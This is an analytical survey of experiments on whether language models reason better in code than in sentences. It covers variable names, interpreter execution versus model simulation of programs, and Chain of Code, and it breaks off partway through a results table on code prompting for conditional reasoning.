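Gao and colleagues used GSM8K to test whether variable names and comments matter. In one worked example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The usual version has names such as `bagel_cost` and `money_spent`. They compared it with one version that has single-letter names and another that has single-letter names and comments. In the last version, the comment above `d = b * c` identifies `d` as the cost of all the bagels.

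With descriptive names, Codex solved 71.8% of the problems. With single-letter names and no comments, it solved 59.0%, which is worse than the 63.1% for chain-of-thought. Adding the comments raised the score to 69.0%. Removing the descriptive names lowered the score by 12.8 points, close to the 11.4 points that Chen and colleagues found.

These results are hard to explain with the pure form of the execution hypothesis. Programs with and without descriptive names have the same structure and use the same interpreter, yet the gap between their scores is larger than the gap between programs and sentences. The names must be helping the model plan. Without them, a model that writes `e = a - d` has to keep track of what each letter stands for. Comments also supply this information, which would explain why they recovered most of the loss.

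Gao and colleagues conclude that text and procedure work better together than either does alone. Their claim that the combination beats procedure alone is well supported, since programs without words did badly. The evidence that it beats text alone is weaker, because their example of text alone is natural-language chain-of-thought, in which Codex also had to do its own arithmetic. The 8.7-point difference between 63.1% and 71.8% could therefore come from the structure of the program, the interpreter or both.

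The same pattern appeared on two tasks that aren't mathematical word problems, one about coloured objects in a row and the other about dates. Removing the comments lowered PAL's scores slightly, but they stayed above chain-of-thought's. When Gao and colleagues also replaced the names with random characters, PAL's scores fell below chain-of-thought's, even though Python still ran the programs.

They also found some evidence that code helps for reasons unrelated to names. For 20 of the questions about coloured objects, they looked for words and symbols to which Codex gave a low probability as it wrote. When it wrote sentences, these were often quantities (in seven examples), positions (six) and the nouns for the objects (six). It was usually more confident in code, perhaps because code often has one standard way to express an idea. For example, sentences called the object furthest to the right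 "the fifth item on the list" or "the third item", depending on how many objects there were, while code always used `objects[-1]`. This could plausibly prevent mistakes, but 20 questions is a small sample, and a model can be confident and wrong.

### Names after training

In all these experiments, the model saw only a handful of examples in its prompt. Jie, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving*, trained models on thousands of solutions instead. They used two sizes of Galactica, a model that had already learned from scientific texts and code, and trained a separate copy on each style of solution. One style was ordinary sentences. The others were programs with descriptive names, programs with names like `v1` and `v2`, and programs with those abstract names plus comments. These are their results for the Python programs, which an interpreter ran:

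| Style of solution | GSM8K, 6.7 billion parameters | GSM8K, 30 billion | SVAMP, 6.7 billion | SVAMP, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 41.0 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 70.1 |
| Abstract names | 56.3 | 65.8 | 59.1 | 73.9 |
| Abstract names and comments | 56.5 | 68.7 | 62.3 | 78.2 |
| Descriptive names | 57.1 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 80.4 |

On GSM8K, descriptive names added only 0.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one, compared with 11 to 13 for Codex. Part of the loss in Codex may therefore have come from prompting it to write programs in a style it had rarely seen, since a model trained to write `v1` and `v2` performs quite well without descriptive names. The SVAMP results don't fit this explanation neatly, because descriptive names added 10.2 and 6.5 points after training but only 1.4 when Chen and colleagues prompted Codex.

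Names made a bigger difference on GSM8K when a model could try each question many times. Jie and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per question from the smaller model. Of the solutions that ran, about the same share were correct with descriptive names (56.7%) as with abstract names (55.3%). But the model found at least one correct solution for 83.6% of the questions with descriptive names and only 70.9% with abstract ones. Descriptive names seem to lead to more varied programs, so a model that fails with one approach may succeed with another.

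When another model picked the best of the 100 solutions, the larger model scored 80.9% using programs with descriptive names, 75.7% using sentences and 74.3% using programs with abstract names. Sentences overtook programs with abstract names, even though only the programs had an interpreter.

Comments were also a less reliable substitute for descriptive names than Gao and colleagues' results suggest. When Jie and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5-turbo with a few examples, it solved 78.0% of GSM8K problems using programs with descriptive names, 72.4% using programs with abstract names and comments, and 75.3% when it reasoned in sentences.

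### Names when the model predicts the output

In the experiments so far, Python ran the programs, so names could affect only how well the model wrote them. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, studied the other stage. They gave newer models finished programs, asked them to work out step by step what each would return, and changed nothing except the names. One of their two tests consisted of 96 fairly complicated solutions to programming contest problems. The percentages of correct predictions on it included:

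| Names in the program | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 99.3 | 80.2 |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 75.5 | 98.6 | 65.3 |
| Strings that look alike | 68.7 | 91.8 | 56.4 |
| Misleading names | 82.3 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

So names can affect simulation as well as planning, at least in some models. But the table doesn't show that the models relied on what the names mean. If they had, misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers, should have done the most damage. Instead, they did less damage than strings such as `11111111` and `111111111111`, which may be hard to tell apart. The original names in contest programs also tend to be very short, typically about two characters, so there wasn't much meaning to lose.

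Le and colleagues suspect that familiar names help models remember programs from their training data. They tested this by giving the programs new inputs and counting how often a model returned the answer to the old input. Llama 4 Maverick did this for nine of the contest programs with the original names and for five when the names were replaced with strings that look alike. Memory can't account for most of the correct answers, but it does mean that a correct prediction of a program's output isn't always evidence that the model followed the steps.

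### When the model has to run its own program

A short experiment in the PAL paper is the one people most often take as settling which parts of the method matter. Gao and colleagues tested whether PAL works because of the Python in the prompt or because of the interpreter. When Codex had to work out the results of its own programs without the interpreter, its score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, only 3.5 points above its score when it answered immediately. They took this as support for their view that the main benefit comes from combining the model with an interpreter.

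Without the interpreter, Codex's accuracy fell to 23.2%, which shows that it could not get the benefit of PAL's programs by itself. If its programs were as good as before, about 72% of them were sound, and it gave the right answer for less than a third of those. Chain-of-thought scored 65.6%, but the gap between that and 23.2% does not show that Codex reasoned better in sentences than in code.

The reason is in the worked examples. For the question about Shawn's toys, the prompt had a program like this (the names here are shorter), with the answer added at the end:

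```python
start = 5
from_mother = 2
from_father = 2
gifts = from_mother + from_father
total = start + gifts
ans = 9
```

The number 4 never appears in the program, which defines `gifts` as the sum of two other variables without giving its value. If the model reasoned in sentences instead, it would write that Shawn got 4 more toys and then that 5 + 4 = 9. It would write down every result that the answer depends on before giving the answer.

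The two versions therefore differ both in format (code or sentences) and in whether they contain intermediate values. The second difference is a confound, because it could explain the result as well as the first. With no partial results to read back, Codex had to do the whole calculation at once, much as if it were answering immediately.

Gao and colleagues overstate their result when they infer that language models can be excellent at making a high-level plan but are "still incapable" of executing one. They never let the model execute its plan one step at a time, which Tong and colleagues later did by having the model reason over its code before answering.

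The experiment shows that a good plan is not enough when the model has to calculate the answer without writing down intermediate results. Codex had a complete and usually sound plan, yet did hardly better than with no plan. In 2022, much of the benefit of chain-of-thought must therefore have come from writing down those results, as well as from deciding what to do.

### How Chain of Code works

A program can have intermediate values if the model writes them down as it goes. *Chain of Code*, by Li, Liang and colleagues, includes an experiment of this kind, although its main aim was to use programs for questions that no ordinary program can answer, such as how many times someone was sarcastic.

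Chen and colleagues had already encountered a simple version of this problem. Some AQuA questions ask what time two trains will meet. Their program could calculate that the trains meet after 2.05 hours, but this result still had to be converted into a clock time. They passed it back to the language model, which worked out the final answer in natural language. In Chain of Code, execution can alternate between the interpreter and the model throughout the program.

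The method has two stages. First, the model writes a program and may call functions that don't exist, as long as their names make clear what they should do. Then the program runs one line at a time. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three lines:

```python
answer = 0
answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")
answer += 1
```

Throughout, the software keeps a record of the program's state, which is the current value of every variable.

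1. Python runs the first line, and the state becomes `{answer = 0}`.
2. Python tries the second line and fails, because nobody has defined `is_sarcastic`. The software catches the error and gives the line to the language model, along with the question, the earlier lines and the history of the state. The model judges that the remark is sarcastic, which counts as 1, and writes the new state, `{answer = 1}`.
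3. Python picks up this new state and runs the third line, and the state becomes `{answer = 2}`.

The software then reads the final answer, 2, from the variable `answer`. The same procedure works inside loops and conditions, so a program could go through a whole essay, query the model about each sentence and do the counting in Python. If the program fails and the software can't recover, the language model answers directly.

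### What happens when the model writes down the values

To find out which parts of this they needed, Li and colleagues tested versions without the interpreter and versions without the language model as a backup. In two of them, the model simulated the entire program. In one of these it gave only the final answer, as in the PAL experiment, and in the other it wrote out the state as it went. They used GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that language models had found difficult. Some of these tasks are mainly algorithmic, such as sorting words, and others mainly test the understanding of language. The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and it saw three worked examples of each task. The scores were:

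| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | Algorithmic tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16 | 55 | 41 | 67 |
| Natural-language chain-of-thought | 63 | 72 | 71 | 74 |
| Simulation without state | 22 | 57 | 50 | 63 |
| Simulation with state | 45 | 63 | 58 | 68 |
| Python alone | 71 | 48 | 80 | 18 |
| Full Chain of Code | 71 | 84 | 95 | 74 |

The GSM8K column is the best check on the PAL result. Without state, simulation scored 22%, close to the 23.2% that Gao and colleagues found with Codex. Writing down the state raised the score to 45%, with the reasoning still in code and still no interpreter. This closed more than half the gap between simulation and chain-of-thought.

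Sentences were still 18 points ahead, although Python got the right answer from 71% of the programs. If the model was simulating programs of the same quality, it executed about 63% of the sound ones correctly with state and 31% without, so most of its losses came from execution. The comparison therefore does not show whether its plans in code were better or worse than its plans in sentences.

Writing out the program's state also solves only part of the problem. In Chain of Code, the model writes the whole program before any values are computed. A chain of sentences mixes steps with their results, so the model can use one result to choose the next step. The format may matter too, because a list of variables after every line of code is probably rarer in training data than worked solutions to arithmetic problems.

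On BIG-Bench Hard, writing the state raised the average from 57% to 63%. The full results show that it raised the score on 13 tasks and lowered it on nine, although Li and colleagues write that it "improves in each task". The gains were largest where the model had to track something that changes. On a task about people who keep swapping objects, the score rose from 24% to 71%. On another, where each person states whether someone else is lying, it rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 96%.

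Simulation with state still scored 9 points below chain-of-thought on average, mostly because of three tasks: arithmetic with nested brackets (0% against 48%), closing a sequence of brackets correctly (1% against 50%) and naming a shape from a drawing command (13% against 66%). On the other 20 tasks, simulation averaged about 72% and chain-of-thought about 75%. The original confound probably remained in the arithmetic task, because the natural program is a single line containing the whole expression, so the only value to write down is the final answer.

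Simulation with state did better than chain-of-thought on seven tasks. The largest difference was on questions about when a person could have gone somewhere, given what they were doing the rest of the day. Chain-of-thought scored 60% and simulation with state scored 93%. No interpreter was involved, so this is the kind of result the scaffolding hypothesis predicts. The intermediate values can't explain the gain either, because simulation without state scored 99%.

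A single task is weak evidence, however, because scores can depend heavily on how someone writes the worked examples. Li and colleagues had three programmers independently write the examples for four tasks. The full method's average scores were similar, from 73% to 77%, but scores on an object-ordering task ranged from 43% to 64%.

### The interpreter and the model as backups for each other

Python on its own averaged 48% on BIG-Bench Hard, below the 55% for immediate answers without reasoning, because Li and colleagues counted a program as wrong if Python couldn't run it. Python alone scored zero on 11 of the 23 tasks, usually because the program called a function that only a language model could carry out. On the other 12, it averaged 91%, compared with about 72% for chain-of-thought.

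Removing the interpreter from the full method lowered the score by 21 points, and removing the language model as a backup lowered it by 36. These drops depend on the mixture of tasks, so they don't measure the relative importance of the two. On GSM8K, the backup made no difference because Python could run the programs by itself. On the language tasks, the full method and chain-of-thought both scored 74%. Nearly all of the full method's advantage over chain-of-thought came from the algorithmic tasks, where Python ran most of the code, and this favours the execution hypothesis.

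A stronger model lost less accuracy when it simulated its code instead of having Python run it. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to solve BIG-Bench Hard without worked examples, writing Python if it would help. GPT-3.5 scored 56% when Python ran the code, 45% when the model simulated it, and 56% with chain-of-thought. GPT-4 scored 82% with Python, 75% with simulation and 78% with chain-of-thought. Simulation therefore scored 3 points below chain-of-thought for GPT-4, compared with 11 points below for GPT-3.5.

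Training can improve simulation further. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on records of real Python programs running, which list each line with the values of the variables. When it had to predict a program's output immediately, it was right 83.4% of the time on a standard test, compared with 72.5% for the similarly sized Qwen3-32B. The team thinks these records probably explain the advantage. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) extends this training so that a model can also predict the state at a chosen point in the program. Codex therefore failed to run its own programs partly because of how OpenAI had trained it, and a model that can follow a program reliably needs an interpreter less.

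## An experiment that separates the language of the reasoning from its execution

When Codex had to give the result of its own program in 2022, the format left no room for intermediate values, so its low score revealed little about code as a language for reasoning. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Tong and colleagues had newer models write a program, reason through it in words and then answer. They compared the results with ordinary reasoning in sentences and with running the same program in Python.

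### Three routes to an answer

They call the three methods routes:

- **Sentences.** The model reasons in sentences and answers. The prompt forbids code.
- **Simulation.** The model writes a Python program, works through it in words and answers. This is code chain-of-thought.
- **Execution.** Python runs the program that the model has just simulated, and the output is the answer. This is program-of-thought.

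The simulation and execution conditions use the same program for each problem, so a difference in their results can't come from one program being better than the other. The prompts for the sentence and simulation conditions are nearly the same, apart from the instruction to write and simulate code.

The experiment uses 40 tasks with answers that software can check, including arithmetic, sorting, searching text, finding shortest paths and planning a travelling salesman's tour. Some come from two existing collections, CLRS-30 and NP-Hard-Eval, and Tong and colleagues wrote the rest. Many tasks have a difficulty setting, such as the number of digits in a sum. There are 1,113 problems in all. Six models attempted each one with three random seeds, which gives 20,034 comparisons of the three routes. The scores, in per cent, were:

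| Model | Sentences | Simulation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| All six | 17.21 | 17.37 | 48.84 |

Switching from sentences to code added 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61). Switching from simulation to Python added 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71). Tong and colleagues calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the problems, keeping all attempts at a problem together because they tend to succeed or fail together. They also ran McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one route succeeded and the other failed, to check whether each route succeeded about equally often in those cases. For sentences against simulation, the p-value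 was 0.39, so the small difference could easily be chance.

The tie also roughly holds within each model. GPT-4o-mini did 1.2 points worse with code (p = 0.007), and Codestral did 0.8 points better (p = 0.03). Codestral specialises in programming, so the familiarity hypothesis predicts that it would do somewhat better with code, but 0.8 points is a very small advantage.

### Where the 31 points come from

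Tong and colleagues break the gap between simulation and execution into two parts. Let C be the event that the program returns the right answer when Python runs it. Let e be the probability that the model gets the result of such a program wrong, and r the probability that it answers correctly although the program is wrong or crashes. Python fails whenever C is false, so its error rate is

P(not C).

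The simulating model fails if it spoils a good program or doesn't recover from a bad one, so its error rate is

P(C) × e + P(not C) × (1 − r).

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

P(C) × e − P(not C) × r.

Python therefore does better unless the model rescues bad programs often enough to make up for the good ones it spoils. The reported figures fill in every case, in per cent of all attempts:

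| | Python right | Python wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation right** | 15.76 | 1.61 | 17.37 |
| **Simulation wrong** | 33.08 | 49.55 | 82.63 |
| **Total** | 48.84 | 51.16 | 100 |

The program was right in 48.84% of cases, but the model still got the result wrong in about 68% of those (33.08 / 48.84). When the program was wrong, the model recovered in only about 3% of cases (1.61 / 51.16). The model was therefore less accurate than the program by 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47 percentage points.

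The formula would hold for any two methods, so the evidence is in the size of the numbers. These numbers don't prove that all 33.08 points came from simulation errors, because a model can write a program, ignore it and guess. Tong and colleagues make the same point about the 1.61%, which they treat as an upper limit on how often a model actually repaired a faulty program.

They conclude that execution is the bottleneck. This fairly describes the gap between the routes, but the programs themselves failed in 51% of attempts, and no interpreter can fix that. Of the failures they classified, 70% were programs that ran but returned a wrong answer, 12% were crashes, 9% were syntax errors and 9% were timeouts. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the other models in that 32% of its failures were timeouts.

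### Which problems produced the gap

Tong and colleagues also group the tasks by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem:

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Problems | Sentences | Simulation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time arithmetic | 3 | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Binary search | 1 | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| Linear (selection, string matching) | 4 | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
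| Quadratic (mostly dynamic programming, strings, graphs) | 16 | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| NP-hard (such as the travelling salesman's tour) | 6 | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| Three other groups: n log n, n² log n and cubic (including some sorting, scheduling and shortest paths) | 10 | 106 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 40 tasks have a score of zero on every route, including execution. A mismatch between the models' answer format and the one the checking software expected seems a more likely cause than lack of ability, because Python can sort a list in one line, yet all six models failed on every attempt. These tasks contain only 106 problems, and leaving them out would give overall scores of about 19.0, 19.2 and 54.0, so the tie doesn't depend on them. They provide no evidence for the tie, however, and the four linear tasks provide little, with scores below 8% on every route.

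The arithmetic tasks are more informative because their scores are well above zero. Code scored only about 1 point higher than sentences on these tasks, and running the code in Python added another 39. On binary search, code scored 6.2 points higher than sentences without an interpreter, but this is a single task with 35 problems.

About a third of the problems are NP-hard, and they account for more than half of the overall gap between simulation and execution. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Tong and colleagues gave Python five scientific libraries, including PuLP, which passes optimisation problems to a ready-made solver. A program can state the problem in a few lines and call the solver without spelling out any of the search. A model simulating that program has no search steps to follow, so it has to find the answer some other way.

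If many of the programs used solvers like this, part of the 31-point gap comes from the solvers' algorithms rather than from reliable execution of the model's own plan. The broad form of the execution hypothesis allows for this, but the 68% error rate would then overstate how badly models follow a program that spells out every step.

### How much the tie rules out

The tie may not count against the scaffolding hypothesis, because poor execution could have hidden a difference in planning. These models gave the right result for about 32% of their sound programs, so a 10-point improvement in planning would have raised the score by only about 3 points.

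With 20,034 comparisons, though, the experiment could have detected a gain of that size. The upper end of the confidence interval is 0.61 points, and 0.61 / 0.32 is about 1.9. If models carry out plans in sentences and in code equally well, writing code raised the share of sound plans by at most about 2 points on these tasks. That would be strong evidence against the strong claim.

The weak point is the assumption that models carry out sound plans equally well in sentences and in code. Suppose that only 40% of the plans in sentences were sound, compared with 49% in code, but that models carried out 43% of the sound sentence plans correctly. They would score 17.2% with sentences, the observed score, and code would have a 9-point advantage in planning despite the tie. Plans in sentences could plausibly be easier for models to carry out, since models can work out each result as they go.

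The experiment can't exclude this because it has no way to score the plans written in sentences separately from their execution. Running the programs in Python showed which were sound. Tong and colleagues could have tested the sentences the same way by translating them into Python, but they did not.

The closest thing to an independent replication is an earlier test that found a similar tie. In one comparison in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025), a benchmark on data structures, six models either wrote Python for an interpreter to run or wrote Python and reasoned through it themselves. The paper concludes that writing code offers little benefit over sentences when the model has to simulate running the code.

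*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compares versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, trained on the same 1,353 GSM8K questions with solutions in sentences, in Python, or in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Both kinds of program led to better results than sentences on a test of arithmetic reasoning, and the small difference between Python and Lean was not significant. But software executed the programs, while the model had to carry out the reasoning in sentences itself. Like the 2022 experiments, this comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of how the reasoning is executed.

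### A theory in which sentences are code plus noise

Tong and colleagues also argue mathematically that code should be at least as good as sentences for a reader that must produce an answer from the trace. They divide every trace into a core B, which determines the answer, and surface wording U, which doesn't. For a problem solved by building up from smaller cases, the core would contain the rule linking each case to smaller ones, the starting values and the final question. The wording would include variable names in code and, in sentences, the choice between phrases such as "reuse previous states" and "work backward from the target".

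In the model, B and U are lists of numbers and the right answer is a weighted sum of the core plus random noise:

Y = θ·B + ε.

Code and sentences have the same core, but sentences have extra variation η in their wording:

U(sentences) = U(code) + η.

The reader predicts the answer as a·B + v·U, where a and v are fixed weights. Because the wording is unrelated to the answer and averages out to zero, the reader's mean squared error splits into one part that depends on how it uses the core, and another that comes from paying attention to wording:

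error = core error + vᵀΣv,

where Σ describes how much the wording varies. The core error is the same for both kinds of trace. The extra variation η can only make the other part larger or leave it unchanged, so no reader of this kind does worse with code.

If a single number describes the wording, the penalty is v² times that number's variance. If the variance is 1 in code and 4 in sentences, the penalty for a reader with v = 0.5 is 0.25 for code and 1 for sentences. A reader that ignores wording has v = 0, so it has no penalty and does equally well with both.

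The proof is correct, but its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. According to the scaffolding hypothesis, a model that writes code arrives at a better plan, which in these terms means a different core. The proof assumes that both traces have the same core, which assumes away the point in dispute. The theory also can't explain a tie, since it is equally compatible with a large advantage for code.

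Two other assumptions are doubtful for language models. The theory assumes that the reader applies the same weights to both kinds of trace, so it doesn't account for a model that has had more practice with one. It also assumes that wording is separate from the plan, but the 2022 experiments with single-letter variable names suggest that wording can affect which plan a model writes. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail when code leaves out something relevant or sentences carry a useful signal, and they describe the theory as a source of intuition, not a new general theorem.

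### Translating the programs back into sentences

To test the idea outside the linear model, Tong and colleagues had models translate their own programs into sentences. They then gave a model the question alone, the question with its original reasoning in sentences, or the question with the translated program. They did this with 1,000 problems for each of three models. If programs lacked something useful that sentences contain, the translations should help less than the original reasoning. Models did better with either kind of text than with the question alone, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

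That is weaker than showing that the two are equally useful. An appendix gives Claude Haiku 4.5's results for seven versions of the translation prompt, and the translated text did worse than the original reasoning in all seven. With no examples in the prompt, translations scored 42.4% and original reasoning scored 55.7%. With five examples, translations scored 50.0%. In the main version, which used ten, translations scored 52.0% and original reasoning scored 56.5%. With 1,000 problems, each of these last two scores has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a real difference of 4 or 5 points could easily fail to reach significance.

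Six of the seven results reuse the same sample of problems and the same score for original reasoning, so the seven aren't independent findings. The translations also improved with more examples, which suggests that some of the loss came from poor translation. Another likely cause is that a program, unlike a chain of sentences, usually contains no partial results. In that case the gap wouldn't be evidence about the quality of the plans. Whatever the cause, the experiment gives no sign that programs contain better plans than sentences do.

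### How reliably models simulate programs

An error rate of 68% on correct programs is unusually high. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to work out what 427 short programs would return for 12 inputs each. The models were right between 85% and 98% of the time, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the kind of input. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four, was right about 94% of the time on ordinary inputs. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, the model of that name worked out the wrong result for at least 59% of the correct programs it had written.

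The programs probably account for much of this difference. Abdollahi and colleagues used programs that averaged 8 to 12 lines, and they prompted the models to follow the order of execution and the changes in each variable. The algorithmic tasks can need far more steps, or a solver. Even on the short programs, the most common mistakes were in computation. For example, Gemini evaluated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9. Giving the models a tool for such calculations corrected 58% of the cases the researchers tried, as the execution hypothesis would predict.

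Models also seem to simulate their own code more accurately than other models' code. In *ReMind* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 correctly simulated 85.5% of its own programs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but only about 48% to 55% of programs written by other models. All the models did best on their own code, though none was perfect. Tong and colleagues had each model simulate its own program, so they tested the more favourable case.

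Longer procedures are harder for models to simulate. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out, in lines such as `S5 = S4 / S2`. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Letting steps refer back to any of the previous seven values, rather than only the most recent ones, also lowered accuracy by about 24 points. Planning can't be the problem here because the plan is in the prompt.

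However, a constant risk of error at each step doesn't seem to explain the decline. If it did, 63% accuracy after 5 steps would mean about 91% reliability per step, and accuracy after 95 steps would be about 0.02%. The average combines models of very different ability, with sizes from 1.5 billion to more than a trillion parameters. Panda and colleagues also found many failures other than arithmetic errors, including stopping before the last step and giving no answer.

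The strongest reasoning models can go much further. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes tests designed to isolate execution from planning. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even two steps when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, managed 200. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. An interpreter is still more reliable and uses less compute for long calculations, but these models should hardly need one for many word problems of the kind that started this debate.

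High scores on short programs can also overstate how well models reason about code. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, sorted 1,200 problems by nine measures of complexity and found that nearly all the programs in earlier tests belonged to the easier group. When they tested ten models on 500 of the problems, accuracy at predicting outputs was about 36% lower on the harder group, which came from real software projects.

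Some correct predictions come from recognising a familiar program. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, made one small change to common list-processing programs, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six models in the three-route experiment, was right 99.3% of the time on the original programs and 68.1% on the altered ones. When it was wrong, it usually gave the original program's output. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini fell only from 100% to 99.9%.

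A newer model isn't always more robust. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) kept the programs from a standard test and changed the inputs. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6%, and it answered correctly on all ten new inputs for only 56% of the programs. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy stayed above 99%, and it answered correctly on all ten for 97% of them. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings, so the models may have done different amounts of reasoning before answering.

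Familiarity matters even more when the rules of the language change. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave open coding models the full rules of a small programming language and asked whether a program would run or break one of those rules. The models did especially badly when the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction. This suggests that they relied on habits from training and didn't consistently apply the rules they were given.

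Models trained specifically to simulate programs still have difficulties. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) studied models that write out the program's state after every command, as Meta's CWM does. They failed mostly because they reached their token limit on long runs or mishandled variables that hold text. They had particular trouble with these variables in all kinds of programs, which Rahmani attributes to how language models split words into tokens.

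### The same comparison with stronger models

These results suggest that the three-route experiment might give different results with models that simulate well. If a model carried out both kinds of plan with almost no mistakes, a difference between the sentence and simulation routes would mostly reflect planning, and the comparison would then be a direct test of the scaffolding hypothesis.

Tong and colleagues tried smaller follow-ups with two coding models and two frontier models. They left out responses that their software couldn't read, so the number of answers differs from route to route:

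| Model | Sentences | Simulation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 47.7% (167 of 350) | 47.7% (167 of 350) | 56.0% (159 of 284) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30.2% (104 of 344) | 26.9% (94 of 350) | 56.2% (168 of 299) |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% (149 of 350) | 41.4% (145 of 350) | 54.0% (175 of 324) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% (174 of 330) | 73.4% (116 of 158) | 77.5% (107 of 138) |

GPT-5.4 repeats the pattern of the main experiment, with a smaller gain from Python. The two coding models also repeat it, at least in percentages. For Grok, however, execution has an advantage only if the 66 missing answers are left out, since Python produced fewer right answers in total than simulation did.

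Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception, scoring almost 21 points higher with simulated code than with sentences. Running the code in Python added only 4 more points. Taken at face value, this is what the scaffolding hypothesis predicts for a model that simulates code well, because most of the gain came without an interpreter.

But the simulation score covers only 158 of the 350 problems. The score on all 350 could be anywhere from 33%, if the 192 missing answers were all wrong, to 88%, if they were all right. The corresponding range for sentences is 50% to 55%, so the missing answers could turn a large advantage for code into a large disadvantage.

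The missing problems may also have been harder than the rest. For example, long problems may have led to long responses that broke the required format. On the 158 problems that remained, Opus could have scored the same 116 with sentences as with code. A score of 58 out of 172 on the others would then give the reported total of 174 out of 330 for sentences, and code would have had no advantage.

Comparing the routes only on problems where both gave a readable answer would remove this distortion, but the result would apply only to those problems. It would be better to fix the format and rerun all 350 problems with more than the single seed that Tong and colleagues used here. They tested one other stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a set-up called a recursive language model. Gemini scored 47.5% with code and 45.2% with sentences, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 29.4% and 30.9% in the same set-up.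 Both differences are much smaller than the 21 points for Opus.

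## Code form on tasks that need no calculation

When Tong and colleagues had models simulate their own programs, code did no better than sentences, but the models' frequent execution errors could have hidden better plans. Questions that need no calculation avoid much of this problem. Deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit, for example, means finding the right rule and checking its conditions, and an interpreter can do little to help. If code still improves the answers, its form is the most likely reason. The best evidence for the scaffolding hypothesis comes from tasks like this, though most of it dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from models far weaker than today's.

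### Rules rewritten as code

Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, studied conditional reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that depend on whether certain conditions hold. In their method, a model first translates a question and its accompanying document into code. The same model then reads the code and answers, and no interpreter runs anything. The code is a simplified Python with `if` statements but no loops or functions, and each original sentence stays in place as a comment above its translation. Suppose that someone sells medicine to a charity and asks whether the sale is free of value-added tax. With shorter names than in the original, the relevant lines are:

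```python
sells_medicine = True
zero_VAT = None  # the variable that answers the question

# medicine or ingredients for medicine
if sells_medicine:
    zero_VAT = True
```

This method mainly changes what the model reads, unlike program-of-thought and code chain-of-thought. A gain would show that models understand rules better when the rules look like code, a claim related to the scaffolding hypothesis but distinct from it.

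The translations aren't always right. In the full version of this example, selling lifeboats rules out the zero rate, even though the document lists lifeboats among the goods that qualify. The mistake does no harm because the seller has no lifeboats. Puerto and colleagues checked ten of GPT-3.5's translations from each dataset by hand and found no mistakes on one dataset and one or two on each of the others.

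The three datasets were ConditionalQA, with questions about public policies such as who can claim a subsidy; ShARC, with questions about government rules that a model must answer with yes, no or "not enough information"; and BoardgameQA, with invented board-game rules that can contradict each other. BoardgameQA has versions that take one, two or three steps of reasoning. Puerto and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and two smaller open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B, with one worked example for each type of answer. The F1 scores, on which 100 is perfect, changed as follows when code replaced plain text:

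| Model | ConditionalQA | ShARC | BoardgameQA, one step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.7 → 60.6 | 63.0 → 55.0 | 51.2 → 58.7 | 37.4 → 55.6 | 27.8 → 50.3 |
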